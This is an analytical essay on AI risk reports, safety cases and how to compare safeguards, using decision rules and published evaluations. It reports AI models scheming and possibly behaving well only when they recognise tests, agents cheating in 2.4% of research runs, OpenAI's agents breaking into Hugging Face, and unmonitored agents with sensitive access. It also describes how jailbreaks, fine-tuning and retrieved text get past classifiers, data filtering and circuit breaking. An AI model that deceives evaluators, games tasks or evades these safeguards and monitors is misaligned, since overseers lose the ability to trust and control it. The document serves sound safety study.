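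In May, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report on the risk that a model could automate research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR added that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it, a possibility Anthropic had left out of its argument.

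METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounted for the corrections METR expected from Anthropic and still found the conclusion poorly supported.

In both 2026 reviews, METR's confidence rested partly on how little had happened since Opus 4.6 came out. This is reasonable evidence that the model cannot automate research, since users who managed it would probably talk about it, but it is weaker evidence against rare, hidden sabotage. The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying persuaded people that it was safe, even though the fatal hazard was present the whole time.

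Several of the known mistakes made the risk look smaller. Anthropic understated the training pressure in its first answer to METR, and it treated the model's weakness against jailbreaks as evidence of limited ability, although METR thought the two were largely unrelated. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic issued a correction to make clear that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of a monitoring system. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern. But reviewers checking a claim of low risk naturally look for mistakes that understate the risk, so the pattern may partly reflect what they looked for.

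Risk reports can contain bad news. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists failures discussed in Anthropic's August 2026 report, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. It is hard to know whether the risk report format encourages such disclosures, because Google DeepMind's safety case against scheming also listed many reasons it might be wrong.

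An outside review may matter more than the document's title. Suppose half of a company's models are dangerous, and the company's authors conclude "very low risk" for 95% of the harmless models and 80% of the dangerous ones. That conclusion should raise your confidence that a model is harmless only from 50% to 54%. If a reviewer endorses 90% of the correct conclusions and 30% of the wrong ones, an endorsement should raise your confidence to 78%. If the reviewer sees only the evidence the company selected, and therefore endorses 60% of the wrong conclusions, an endorsement should raise it only to 64%.

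Outsiders have also begun to write such reports. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication. METR cautions that it ran the exercise as a pilot and did not design it "to provide robust accountability".

### Hearing both sides

Another way to counter the bias is to have someone argue that the system is dangerous. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest reviewing this argument, which they call a risk case, alongside the safety case. They borrow the term from Haddon-Cave, who instead wanted risk cases to replace safety cases.

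Feakins and colleagues point out this difference and object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. But according to the official record in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the ministry rejected the new name because it thought a change would cause confusion, and accepted most of the substance, including the new definition for use in military aviation. Slides from the regulator it created after the review, UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), list 80 of 84 recommendations as accepted. None of this involved a second document arguing against the first, so the ministry's decision provides little evidence about whether Clymer and colleagues' idea would work.

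Feakins and colleagues also argue that a proper safety case gathers evidence of risk throughout development, so the people writing one should already be doing what Greenblatt wants. They think his criticism applies to how AI researchers have used safety cases, and that it repeats safety engineers' long-standing worry about "paper safety", meaning documents that merely approve a decision already made. This is a fair defence of the method as its supporters intend it, but the Nimrod safety case belonged to an established tradition with standards, notations and an independent adviser, and its writers still missed the main danger.

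People who write an opposing case also have a conclusion to reach, and may exaggerate. They need access to the model and the company's records, or they will have to build their argument from evidence the other side chose. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote counter-cases from outside the company and still found important gaps, which suggests that even limited opposition can be useful. The person deciding between the two cases must understand both well enough to avoid simply choosing the better-written one.

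### Would comparing mitigations avoid the bias?

Authors who compare mitigations do not have to conclude that anything is safe. If a company asks them which of two filters works better, they can name either one or report that they could not tell. Haddon-Cave's definition of a risk case already requires some comparison, because it relies on the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

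But an author can still favour one option. Suppose filter A misses 2% of attacks and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless requests, while filter B misses 5% and wrongly blocks 0.5%. If the company adds the two percentages, A scores 5 and B scores 5.5, so A wins with the lower score. If the company gives wrongly blocked requests twice the weight, A scores 8 and B scores 6, so B wins. Either weighting could be reasonable, and a team that sees the results first can choose the one that favours the filter it built. It can also check the other filter's successes more closely than those of its own.

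The choice of which options to compare matters even more, because a team might compare A and B fairly but never mention a third option, such as offering the model only to vetted customers. Companies could reduce these problems by setting the criteria before testing and asking people who did not build the safeguards to propose alternatives.

Commercial pressure on the authors is probably weakest when every option they compare would allow the company to release the model. If the options include a long delay or no release, the authors could again reach a conclusion that their employer would much prefer they didn't.

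## How can mitigations be compared when none is known to be enough?

A developer can often tell which of its safeguards is best without knowing whether the best one is good enough. It lists its options, estimates how each would turn out under each threat it takes seriously, and ranks them by a rule it chose in advance. Even very large errors may not change the ranking if they affect every estimate alike, but a fairly small error in the estimate for one option can change it.

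### The parts of a comparison

A written comparison needs six things:

- Options: the safeguards the company could use, alone or combined, and also restricted release, delay and no release.
- Criteria: the reduction in risk, the cost, the delay, the benefit that users lose, and how easily the company could reverse the choice. The company fixes these before it sees any results.
- Scenarios: the possible situations in which the options would perform differently, such as whether the main danger comes from users or from the model itself.
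- Evidence: an estimate for each option in each scenario, with the reasons for it.
- A decision rule, which turns the estimates into a choice.
- A record of the rejected options, with the reason for rejecting each one and the finding that would bring it back.

Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they guard against it, which gives them a standard order for considering options. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adapts this order to AI, starting with the training data and moving on to the model, the software around it and wider society. The order assumes that measures built into a product last longer than measures added to it, which is doubtful for AI. A developer can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but attackers can often recover it with clever prompts or further training. Filtering the training data seems to work better against complex scientific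 knowledge than against simple tendencies such as abusive language. So a developer has to compare the options for each threat instead of picking whichever comes first in the order.

### An example with two threats

Suppose a company has time to put only one of three measures in place before it releases a model: classifiers, which automatically block dangerous requests and answers; alignment training, which teaches the model to act as its developer intends; or vetted access, which means selling only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

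The company doesn't know whether the main threat is misuse by people or misaligned action, meaning harm that the model causes by pursuing aims nobody gave it. These invented figures are its estimates of the chance of a serious incident in a year:

| Measure | If misuse is the main threat | If misaligned action is the main threat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 2% | 9% | 5 points |
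| Alignment training | 8% | 4% | 6 points |
| Vetted access | 4% | 5% | 2 points |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the actual situation. If misuse is the main threat, classifiers are best, and vetted access has a regret of 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. If misaligned action is the main threat, alignment training is best, and vetted access has a regret of 5 − 4 = 1 point. The largest regret for vetted access is therefore 2 points.

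Let p be the probability that misuse is the main threat. The expected risks, in percent, are:

- Classifiers: 2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 7p
- Alignment training: 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p
- Vetted access: 4p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − p

Vetted access beats alignment training when p is above 0.2, and beats classifiers when p is below about 0.67. At p = 0.5, the risks are 4.5% for vetted access, 5.5% for classifiers and 6% for alignment training. Vetted access is therefore the best choice for a company whose estimate of p falls between 0.2 and about 0.67, even though a company that knew which threat was real would never choose it.

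Two people who put p at 0.3 and 0.6 would choose the same measure, even though they disagree a good deal about AI. They would also agree that every measure fails if the limit is 1% per year, because the lowest figure in the table is 2%. Whether a company in this position should release the model at all is a separate question, and answering it requires a minimum standard.

### Choosing a decision rule

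The company can rule out some options without estimating probabilities or weighting the criteria. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion in every scenario, and better on at least one criterion in at least one scenario. The classifier in the table dominates an older classifier with risks of 3% and 10% and no advantage in cost or speed, so the company can rule out the older one whatever p is. Ruling out dominated options rarely leaves only one, and none of the three measures in the table dominates another.

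The calculation with p uses expected value, which requires probabilities. Expected value also treats a certain loss of 5 as equal to a 5% chance of losing 100, unless the company gives extra weight to large losses. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, review a long line of theory supporting expected value, beginning with Leonard Savage in 1954. This theory shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had probabilities in mind, even if they never state any.

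Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities. It chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is vetted access. Britain's National Grid has used the rule to decide which electricity network reinforcements to start each year. Climate economists use it too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 models from published research, derived candidate policies from them, and ranked these by their largest regret.

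A simpler rule would be to minimise the worst outcome, but a single terrible scenario can then determine the choice. Suppose the company adds a scenario in which thieves steal the model, where the risk of a serious incident is 30% with classifiers or vetted access and 29% with alignment training. Under this rule, the company would choose alignment training because of that one-point difference. Under minimax regret, it would still choose vetted access, because the regret of vetted access in the new scenario is only 1 percentage point. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, likewise finds the worst-outcome rule often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

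Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst outcome gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325, the best any rule could achieve. Ignoring the probabilities therefore raised the average cost only slightly, but the test only covered equally likely scenarios.

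### Where minimax regret goes wrong

When options are compared by their largest regret, adding an option that the company rejects can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose better classifiers reduce the 9% in the table to 7%. Vetted access still has the smallest largest regret, at 2 points against 3 for classifiers. Now suppose the company also considers selling no access and using the model only internally, with wide permissions. The risk is 0% if misuse is the main threat and 20% if misaligned action is. The largest regret of this option is 16 points, so the company rejects it. But it lowers the best possible result under misuse from 2% to 0%, which raises the largest regret of vetted access to 4 points. The largest regret of classifiers is still 3 points, so the company now chooses them.

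A manager who prefers classifiers therefore has a reason to put the hopeless option on the list. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for contracts could game the rule in this way. They also prove that a rule based only on regrets can keep a third option from changing the order of the other two only if it amounts to minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities. A company can make manipulation harder by measuring regret against the middle option instead of the best one.

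Minimax regret can also pick an option that no probabilities would justify. Anderson and Zachary give an example with these costs, which are also the regrets:

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks X, whose largest regret is 4. But tossing a coin between Y and Z would give average losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than X's in every scenario. Vetted access doesn't have this problem, because it has the lowest expected risk for a wide range of p. Any company that uses the rule should check its own choice for this problem.

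Separate teams can also reach a different answer from the one they would reach together. Suppose a company is considering two safeguards against the same threat. Building either one wastes 3 units if the threat isn't real, and leaving either one out loses 4 units if it is. Two teams that each apply the rule to one safeguard will both build theirs, since 3 is less than 4. One team deciding about both would build only one, because its largest regret is then 4, compared with 6 for building both and 8 for building neither.

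The choice of scenarios matters at least as much as the rule. Suppose the company is deciding how strict to make a filter, and in each scenario regret rises steadily on either side of the best setting. Anderson and Zachary's results imply that at most two scenarios then determine the answer, even if the company listed fifty. Adding one extreme scenario can greatly change how strict the filter should be. The company still has to guess which scenarios to include, and that guess is as important as the guesses about probabilities it avoided.

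### Stress tests and scores

Robust decision making is a method for choosing between options when no trustworthy forecast is available. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for policymakers who would otherwise plan for a single best-estimate future. Analysts test each option against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it does badly. They can then improve the option or decide in advance when to abandon it. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

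The company could stress-test vetted access by asking what happens if customers sell their accounts to strangers. Suppose that, if misuse is the main threat, each 1% of accounts sold adds 1 point to the risk. At p = 0.5, vetted access then remains better than classifiers until customers have sold 2% of accounts. The company could monitor sales and have classifiers ready before sales reach that level. It doesn't have to predict how many customers will sell their accounts, but someone does have to identify account sales as a possible problem.

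To include the other criteria, the company can use multi-criteria scoring, multiplying the score on each criterion by a weight and adding up the results. This assumes that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Suppose vetted access reduces the model's benefit to users by 20%, classifiers reduce it by 5% by blocking harmless requests, and alignment training doesn't reduce it. Not releasing the model removes all the benefit and, for simplicity, all the risk.

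The weight, w, is the number of points of yearly risk that the company considers as bad as losing the whole benefit. If w is 8 and p is 0.5, classifiers score 5.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.9, alignment training 6, vetted access 6.1 and no release 8. The lowest score wins, so the company chooses classifiers. Other weights give other answers:

| Weight on the benefit (w) | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 5.6 | No release |
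| 5.6 to 6.7 | Vetted access |
| 6.7 to 10 | Classifiers |
| Above 10 | Alignment training |

Vetted access clearly has the lowest risk of the three measures, but it is now the best choice only for a narrow range of w. Testing the model can't determine what w should be, because w expresses how much danger people would accept for the benefit. To choose a measure with this calculation, though, the company has to state that amount. With these figures, anyone who wants to release the model must think its benefit is worth at least a 5.6% yearly risk of a serious incident.

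*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes these methods as largely untested for frontier AI. It also describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for the field, because uncertainty is great and many harms are hard to quantify. Any weighted score has the same problems. A company might do better to publish the table of weights instead of a single total, because the table shows which weights would change its choice.

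### When is more evidence worth having?

Research into which threat is real would help the company only if the result could change its choice. At p = 0.5, a company that learned the truth before choosing would pick classifiers half the time, with a risk of 2%, and alignment training half the time, with a risk of 4%. The average is 3%, compared with 4.5% for vetted access. Learning which threat is real would therefore save at most 1.5 points. (The most it could save at any value of p is about 1.7 points, when p is about 0.67.)

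Real studies are less reliable. This is how much a study would save at p = 0.5 if it gave the right answer with the chance shown, whichever threat was real:

| Chance of the right answer | Average risk after the study | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% | None |
| 80% | 4.1% | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 3.55% | 0.95 points |
| 100% | 3% | 1.5 points |

The 60% study would not change the choice, because it moves p only to 0.6 or 0.4, and vetted access is the best measure at both values. A study can improve this choice only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If engineers could use the same weeks to improve identity checks, and this cut the risk of vetted access by half a point under both threats, it would reduce the expected risk by more than the 80% study would.

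Comparing mitigations therefore has different priorities from making a safety case. The researcher who doubted that companies could make strong safety cases in time takes a similar view of evaluations. If a company would carry on regardless, the researcher thinks evaluations are most useful when they could give clear evidence of danger or help people choose between safety techniques. A test is much less useful if it could support a safety case but a bad result would change nobody's plans.

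That seems right for a company whose plans are fixed. But clear evidence of danger is valuable even if it doesn't change the ranking, because it might persuade a board or a government to consider an option nobody had taken seriously, such as a long delay. The researcher also accepts that someone more hopeful about regulation could value evaluations differently, since a regulator might act on a bad result even if the company wouldn't.

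Later evidence is also more useful if the company can reverse its choice. Suppose it starts with vetted access, learns after three months which threat is real, and switches to the best measure against that threat for the remaining nine months. The risk for the year is about 0.25 × 4.5% + 0.75 × 3%, or 3.4%. If the company instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't take the copies back when it learns more.

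### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A company can rank two filters without knowing the number of attacks, and it can also rank mitigations correctly despite any other error that affects every option equally. Suppose every risk in the first table is actually one fifth of the company's estimate, perhaps because a serious incident is much harder to cause than its experts assumed. At p = 0.5, the true risk is 0.9% with vetted access, 1.1% with classifiers and 1.2% with alignment training. Vetted access therefore meets the 1% limit, although the company's estimate put it above the limit. The ranking doesn't change, and it wouldn't change if every risk were twice the estimate either.

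This works only if the error is the same in both columns. Suppose the company has overestimated the number of criminals, so that its estimates of the risks from misuse are ten times too high but its estimates of the risks from misaligned action are right. The true average risks at p = 0.5 are then 4.6% for classifiers, 2.4% for alignment training and 2.7% for vetted access. Alignment training has the lowest average risk, even though the company made the same mistake about all three measures.

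The ranking is even more sensitive to an error in one row. At p = 0.5, vetted access loses its lead if its true risks are more than 22% higher than estimated and the other figures are right. That margin is small compared with the factor of three that HSE allows for in industrial calculations.

Such errors are likely when a company tests each measure in a different way. It might test classifiers with a red team, alignment training with simulated scenarios, and vetted access by looking at past identity fraud. If the model recognises the simulations and behaves well in them, alignment training will look better, but the estimate for vetted access won't change. A company has more reason to trust a ranking of two classifiers that faced the same red team than a ranking of a classifier and a training method.

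Combined measures cause another difficulty, because the best pair need not consist of the best single measures. Suppose that misuse is the main threat and the risk with no safeguards is 20%. Classifiers leave a tenth of it, vetted access a fifth and alignment training two-fifths. If the measures work independently:

- Vetted access with classifiers leaves 20% × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4%.
- Vetted access with alignment training leaves 20% × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.6%.

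But the company may have to loosen its classifiers for vetted security researchers, whose ordinary work looks like an attack. A criminal who steals one of their accounts then gets past both measures. If this shared weakness raises the risk with vetted access and classifiers to 3%, the other pair is better. The company can find this out only by testing the measures together.

The choice of criteria can also determine the result in advance. A team that built the classifiers might define a serious incident as one in which a person uses the model to cause harm. This reasonable-sounding definition excludes the second column of the table, so classifiers win with 2%. Fixing the criteria before testing doesn't prevent this if the same team writes them, so people who built none of the measures should help write the definition.

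Finally, the advantage disappears once the company weighs risk against something else. With a weight of 8 on the benefit, the company chose classifiers. If all the risks are twice as high as estimated, not releasing is best, and if they are half as high, alignment training is best. An error that changes all the risk estimates by the same factor can therefore change the decision about release, even though it doesn't change how the safeguards rank on risk alone. To decide about release, the company still needs to know roughly how large the risk is.

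### Comparing with a baseline

The existing guidance on safety cases has little to offer someone who wants to compare safeguards. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments in them into six overlapping types:

- Demonstrative: several layers of protection each meet their requirements.
- Comparative: the system is no worse than a reference system.
- Risk-based: the estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a recognised framework for managing risk.
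- Causal: the developer has found what caused a failure and removed it.
- Capability-oriented: the system cannot do the harm, because of controls around it or limits within it.
- Normative: the system conforms to accepted standards.

The comparative type compares a whole system with a baseline rather than one mitigation with another. One of their examples is a claim that a system makes no more classification errors than people do. They also offer a pattern for when nobody knows the correct answers. Its top claim is that the system is at least as safe as a chosen comparator. The sub-claims are that it is as consistent, as capable on safety-related tasks, and as hard to push into harmful behaviour. The developer must also show that any shortfall is within a set margin and explain why the comparator is fair.

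Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to a government office where two people score each bid for a contract. A pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o. On 200 artificial bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% for the two people and 2.8% for a person working with the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse, and also check that 2.8% is below a 5% threshold.

The evidence is weak, since the difference is only 0.2 percentage points and two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. Even perfect evidence would show only whether the office may replace a person with the model. A mitigation comparison would include other options, such as keeping both people and adding the model as a third reader, having a person recheck every bid near the cut-off, or using a different model.

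Baseline comparisons have another weakness when a developer repeats them. Suppose each new version of a model passes if its risk is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. After ten versions, the risk could be 2.6 times as high, although every version passed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can hide such a rise in absolute risk. Comparing safeguards for one model doesn't cause or reveal this drift.

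### What a mitigation comparison would claim

For the company with three measures, the argument might look like this:

- Top claim: if the company releases this model in the next year, vetted access will leave a lower expected risk of a serious incident than classifiers or alignment training would.
- Sub-claim 1: the company could not put any other measure, or any combination, in place by the release date.
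- Sub-claim 2: the company fixed its criteria, including the definition of a serious incident, before it began testing.
- Sub-claim 3: the company has missed no threat that would change the ranking.
- Sub-claim 4: the chance that misuse is the main threat is between 0.3 and 0.6.
- Sub-claim 5: compared with the estimates for the other two measures, the estimate for vetted access is not more than 10% too low.

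The last two sub-claims have to be compatible. At p = 0.3, alignment training has a risk of 5.2% and vetted access 4.7%, so vetted access would still have the lower risk if its estimate were wrong by up to about 11%. At p = 0.6, classifiers have a risk of 4.8% and vetted access 4.4%, so the margin is about 9%, which is slightly too small. The company can find this problem before release with simple arithmetic, and would then have to narrow the range for p or find better evidence about vetted access.

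Sub-claim 3 is easier to support than its equivalent in a safety case, because in a comparison a missed threat matters only if it affects the measures differently. For example, theft of the model might add about the same risk whichever measure the company chose, so overlooking it would not change the ranking. Sub-claim 5 has no equivalent in a safety case and is probably the hardest to support, for the same reasons that errors in one row are likely.

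The argument is not meant to show whether 4.5% is acceptable or whether the company should release the model. The company should include not releasing the model in its record of rejected options, along with the value it placed on the benefit of release. It might also record that it rejected classifiers because of the 9% risk from misaligned action, and that it would reconsider them if p rose above 0.67 or customers began selling their accounts.

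Barrett and colleagues would ask the decision-maker to show that they can explain the decision, reason about it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. An auditor could use the table to test this. The decision-maker should know, without being told, that a study raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 would not change the decision, but one raising it to 0.8 would mean switching to classifiers.

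## What have measured comparisons of mitigations found?

Researchers have measured large differences between mitigations, but they usually tested them against one kind of attack, and a different attack can reverse their ranking. The best evidence is about safeguards against people who want a model's help with weapons. Researchers have much less evidence about safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own.

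### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are models that detect and block content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in requests and answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two versions of their classifiers in different ways. For the first, they offered people up to $15,000 to get past the classifiers. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total trying. No one submitted a report that answered all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it impractical as a commercial product.

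The second version was much more practical. Its refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automatically generated attacks instead of human attackers, so the thousands of hours of human testing apply to the first version, not the one with the low refusal rate. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the second version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

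The increase of 0.38 percentage points was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers in that test covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method for the wider list of weapons, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

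A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems, again with human attackers:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
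| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in computing overhead is the most convincing result. The final version runs its compute-intensive check on only about 5.5% of traffic, and Anthropic estimates that this version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run a model.

The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the oldest system and one in the newest. If the two systems were equally weak, the newest would have had one or none about 15% of the time, because it faced fewer attempts. The systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments partway through. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

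Anthropic describes the newer refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38%. But the previous generation refused only 0.073% in the later comparison, so the drop there is about a third. The final version also refuses more ordinary traffic than the two-stage system does. A company that cared more about wrongful refusals than computing costs might reasonably choose the two-stage system.

### Filtering the training data or fixing the model later

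Classifiers like these don't help much once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run the model without the classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two safeguards that are part of the model itself. One was filtering the training data to remove biology text that might help somebody make a weapon. The other was circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous topics.

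They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on biology questions that stand in for knowledge of weapons. The better safeguard depended on what the attacker did:

| What the attacker does | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | About equal | About equal |
| Shows the model example questions and answers | Weaker | Stronger |
| Trains the model on dangerous text | Holds up for 10,000 training steps | Fails much sooner |
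| Gives the model a text containing the answer | Fails | Holds up |
| Does both of the last two | Fails | Fails |

Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on harmless encyclopaedia text. A customer who adapted such a model for ordinary work could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Using both safeguards protected better against several attacks, but not against the combination in the last row.

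Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. But the stronger filter discarded more than 8% of the documents, which they acknowledge could affect the model in ways that standard tests miss.

It is hard to know how much protection a model would gain in practice from resisting 10,000 training steps. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker with the right text could easily continue. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the right text may be the main difficulty. The benchmark they used and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. If obtaining the text is the main difficulty, filtering would do much more against a novice than against an expert who already has it.

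The test is also only a rough measure of danger. In the original version of the benchmark, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of four answers, compared with 25% by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. But answering questions about viruses is still much easier than making a weapon. Their models were also far less capable than the best models of 2025.

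Filtering the training data may work better when the developer also trains the model to become worse at the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this combination in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The model also performed somewhat worse on the text that the developer wanted to keep.

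All these methods also take knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter, but judges filtering safer than the safeguards developers can now add after training. It suggests that developers could later teach a filtered model this material without retraining it from scratch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers filtering one of the most durable defences, but recommends against relying on it alone.

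### Training against bad behaviour

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the best-known result for harm that a model causes on its own. Scheming fell from over 10% to under 1% after they used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts.

A rival explanation is that the training made the model better at recognising tests. A model that recognises half of its tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 20% of the others has a measured misbehaviour rate of 10%. If training only raises the share of tests it recognises to 95%, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the model still misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. If researchers could reliably identify tests that the model recognised neither before nor after training, they could separate the two explanations by comparing its misbehaviour rates on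 those tests before and after.

The result also compares using deliberative alignment with not using it. Choosing between deliberative alignment and another training method would require testing both on the same model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared far more methods than human researchers could have tried. They asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one on a small model for about half an hour, and building on one another's results.

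For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise the idea after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors of about 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues point out both limitations and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

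The scoring rule probably also favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on several benchmarks, then took the geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, while one that closed 10% on all three scored 10%. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. The agents could notice that a benchmark was lowering their score and change their method, but the researchers could not.

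Two results give stronger evidence that the agents' methods worked. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also beat the untrained model on almost every problem in simulated conversations that were not used to choose them. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others, so a safeguard that a developer has tuned to a single test may not improve results on other tests.

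The agents were also cheap. A 48-hour search with five agents cost at most $960 at $4 an hour each, not counting the graphics processors, while one eight-hour proposal from a researcher cost $1,200 at $150 an hour. However, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored and had to exclude those runs.

This kind of search needs a problem that researchers can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer could then mistake the mitigation whose faults are hardest to see for the best one.

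### Testing with and without the safeguards

To measure a mitigation's effect, a developer has to test the model with and without it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies rarely reported both results at the start of 2025.

Either result can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still be dangerous if stolen, because thieves could remove its safeguards, so the company also needs to know what the model can do without them. If a model has no dangerous abilities even without safeguards, testing them is useful because a failure shows the company that they will not be ready for a more capable model.

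Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They measured how much the models knew with about 400 chemistry questions that seemed too harmless to trigger a refusal. Then they asked 39 openly dangerous versions:

| Model | Knowledge | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

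o1 looks about as safe as Claude or Gemini if judged only by refusals, but it has more knowledge, so its developer has more reason to worry about theft. The evidence is thin, since 10–15% of 39 questions is only four to six answers. Bowen and colleagues also had to estimate the models' knowledge from the public versions, because companies keep the versions without safeguards private.

Bowen and colleagues argue that safeguard tests should help people decide what to do next, as well as support a safety case. They are answering the objection that a developer needs only one convincing safety case, so nobody needs to test the safeguards if the model cannot cause harm without them. Their answer seems right, and it is the strongest reason for a developer to test safeguards even when its safety case does not need the results.

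A developer has to add safeguards one at a time to measure how much each contributes, because a single before-and-after comparison shows only their combined effect. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of the prompts from their bounty programme. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one with ordinary safety training. Adding a classifier for requests reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding another for answers reduced it to 0.5%. The order can affect how much each safeguard appears to contribute, because later ones have fewer attacks left to stop.

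### Prices

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its own models' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring requires an extra 20% of the computing used by the monitored work, though this could vary widely between kinds of work. At that rate, monitoring 30% of a company's computing would raise its total computing by 6%.

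Comparing mitigations requires knowing how much harm each one prevents, as well as its overhead. Help Net Security reports no estimate of the harm the monitoring prevents. The overhead of only 1% for Anthropic's classifiers also doesn't show that the monitoring is poor value, because the classifiers guard against users and the monitoring guards against the company's own models.

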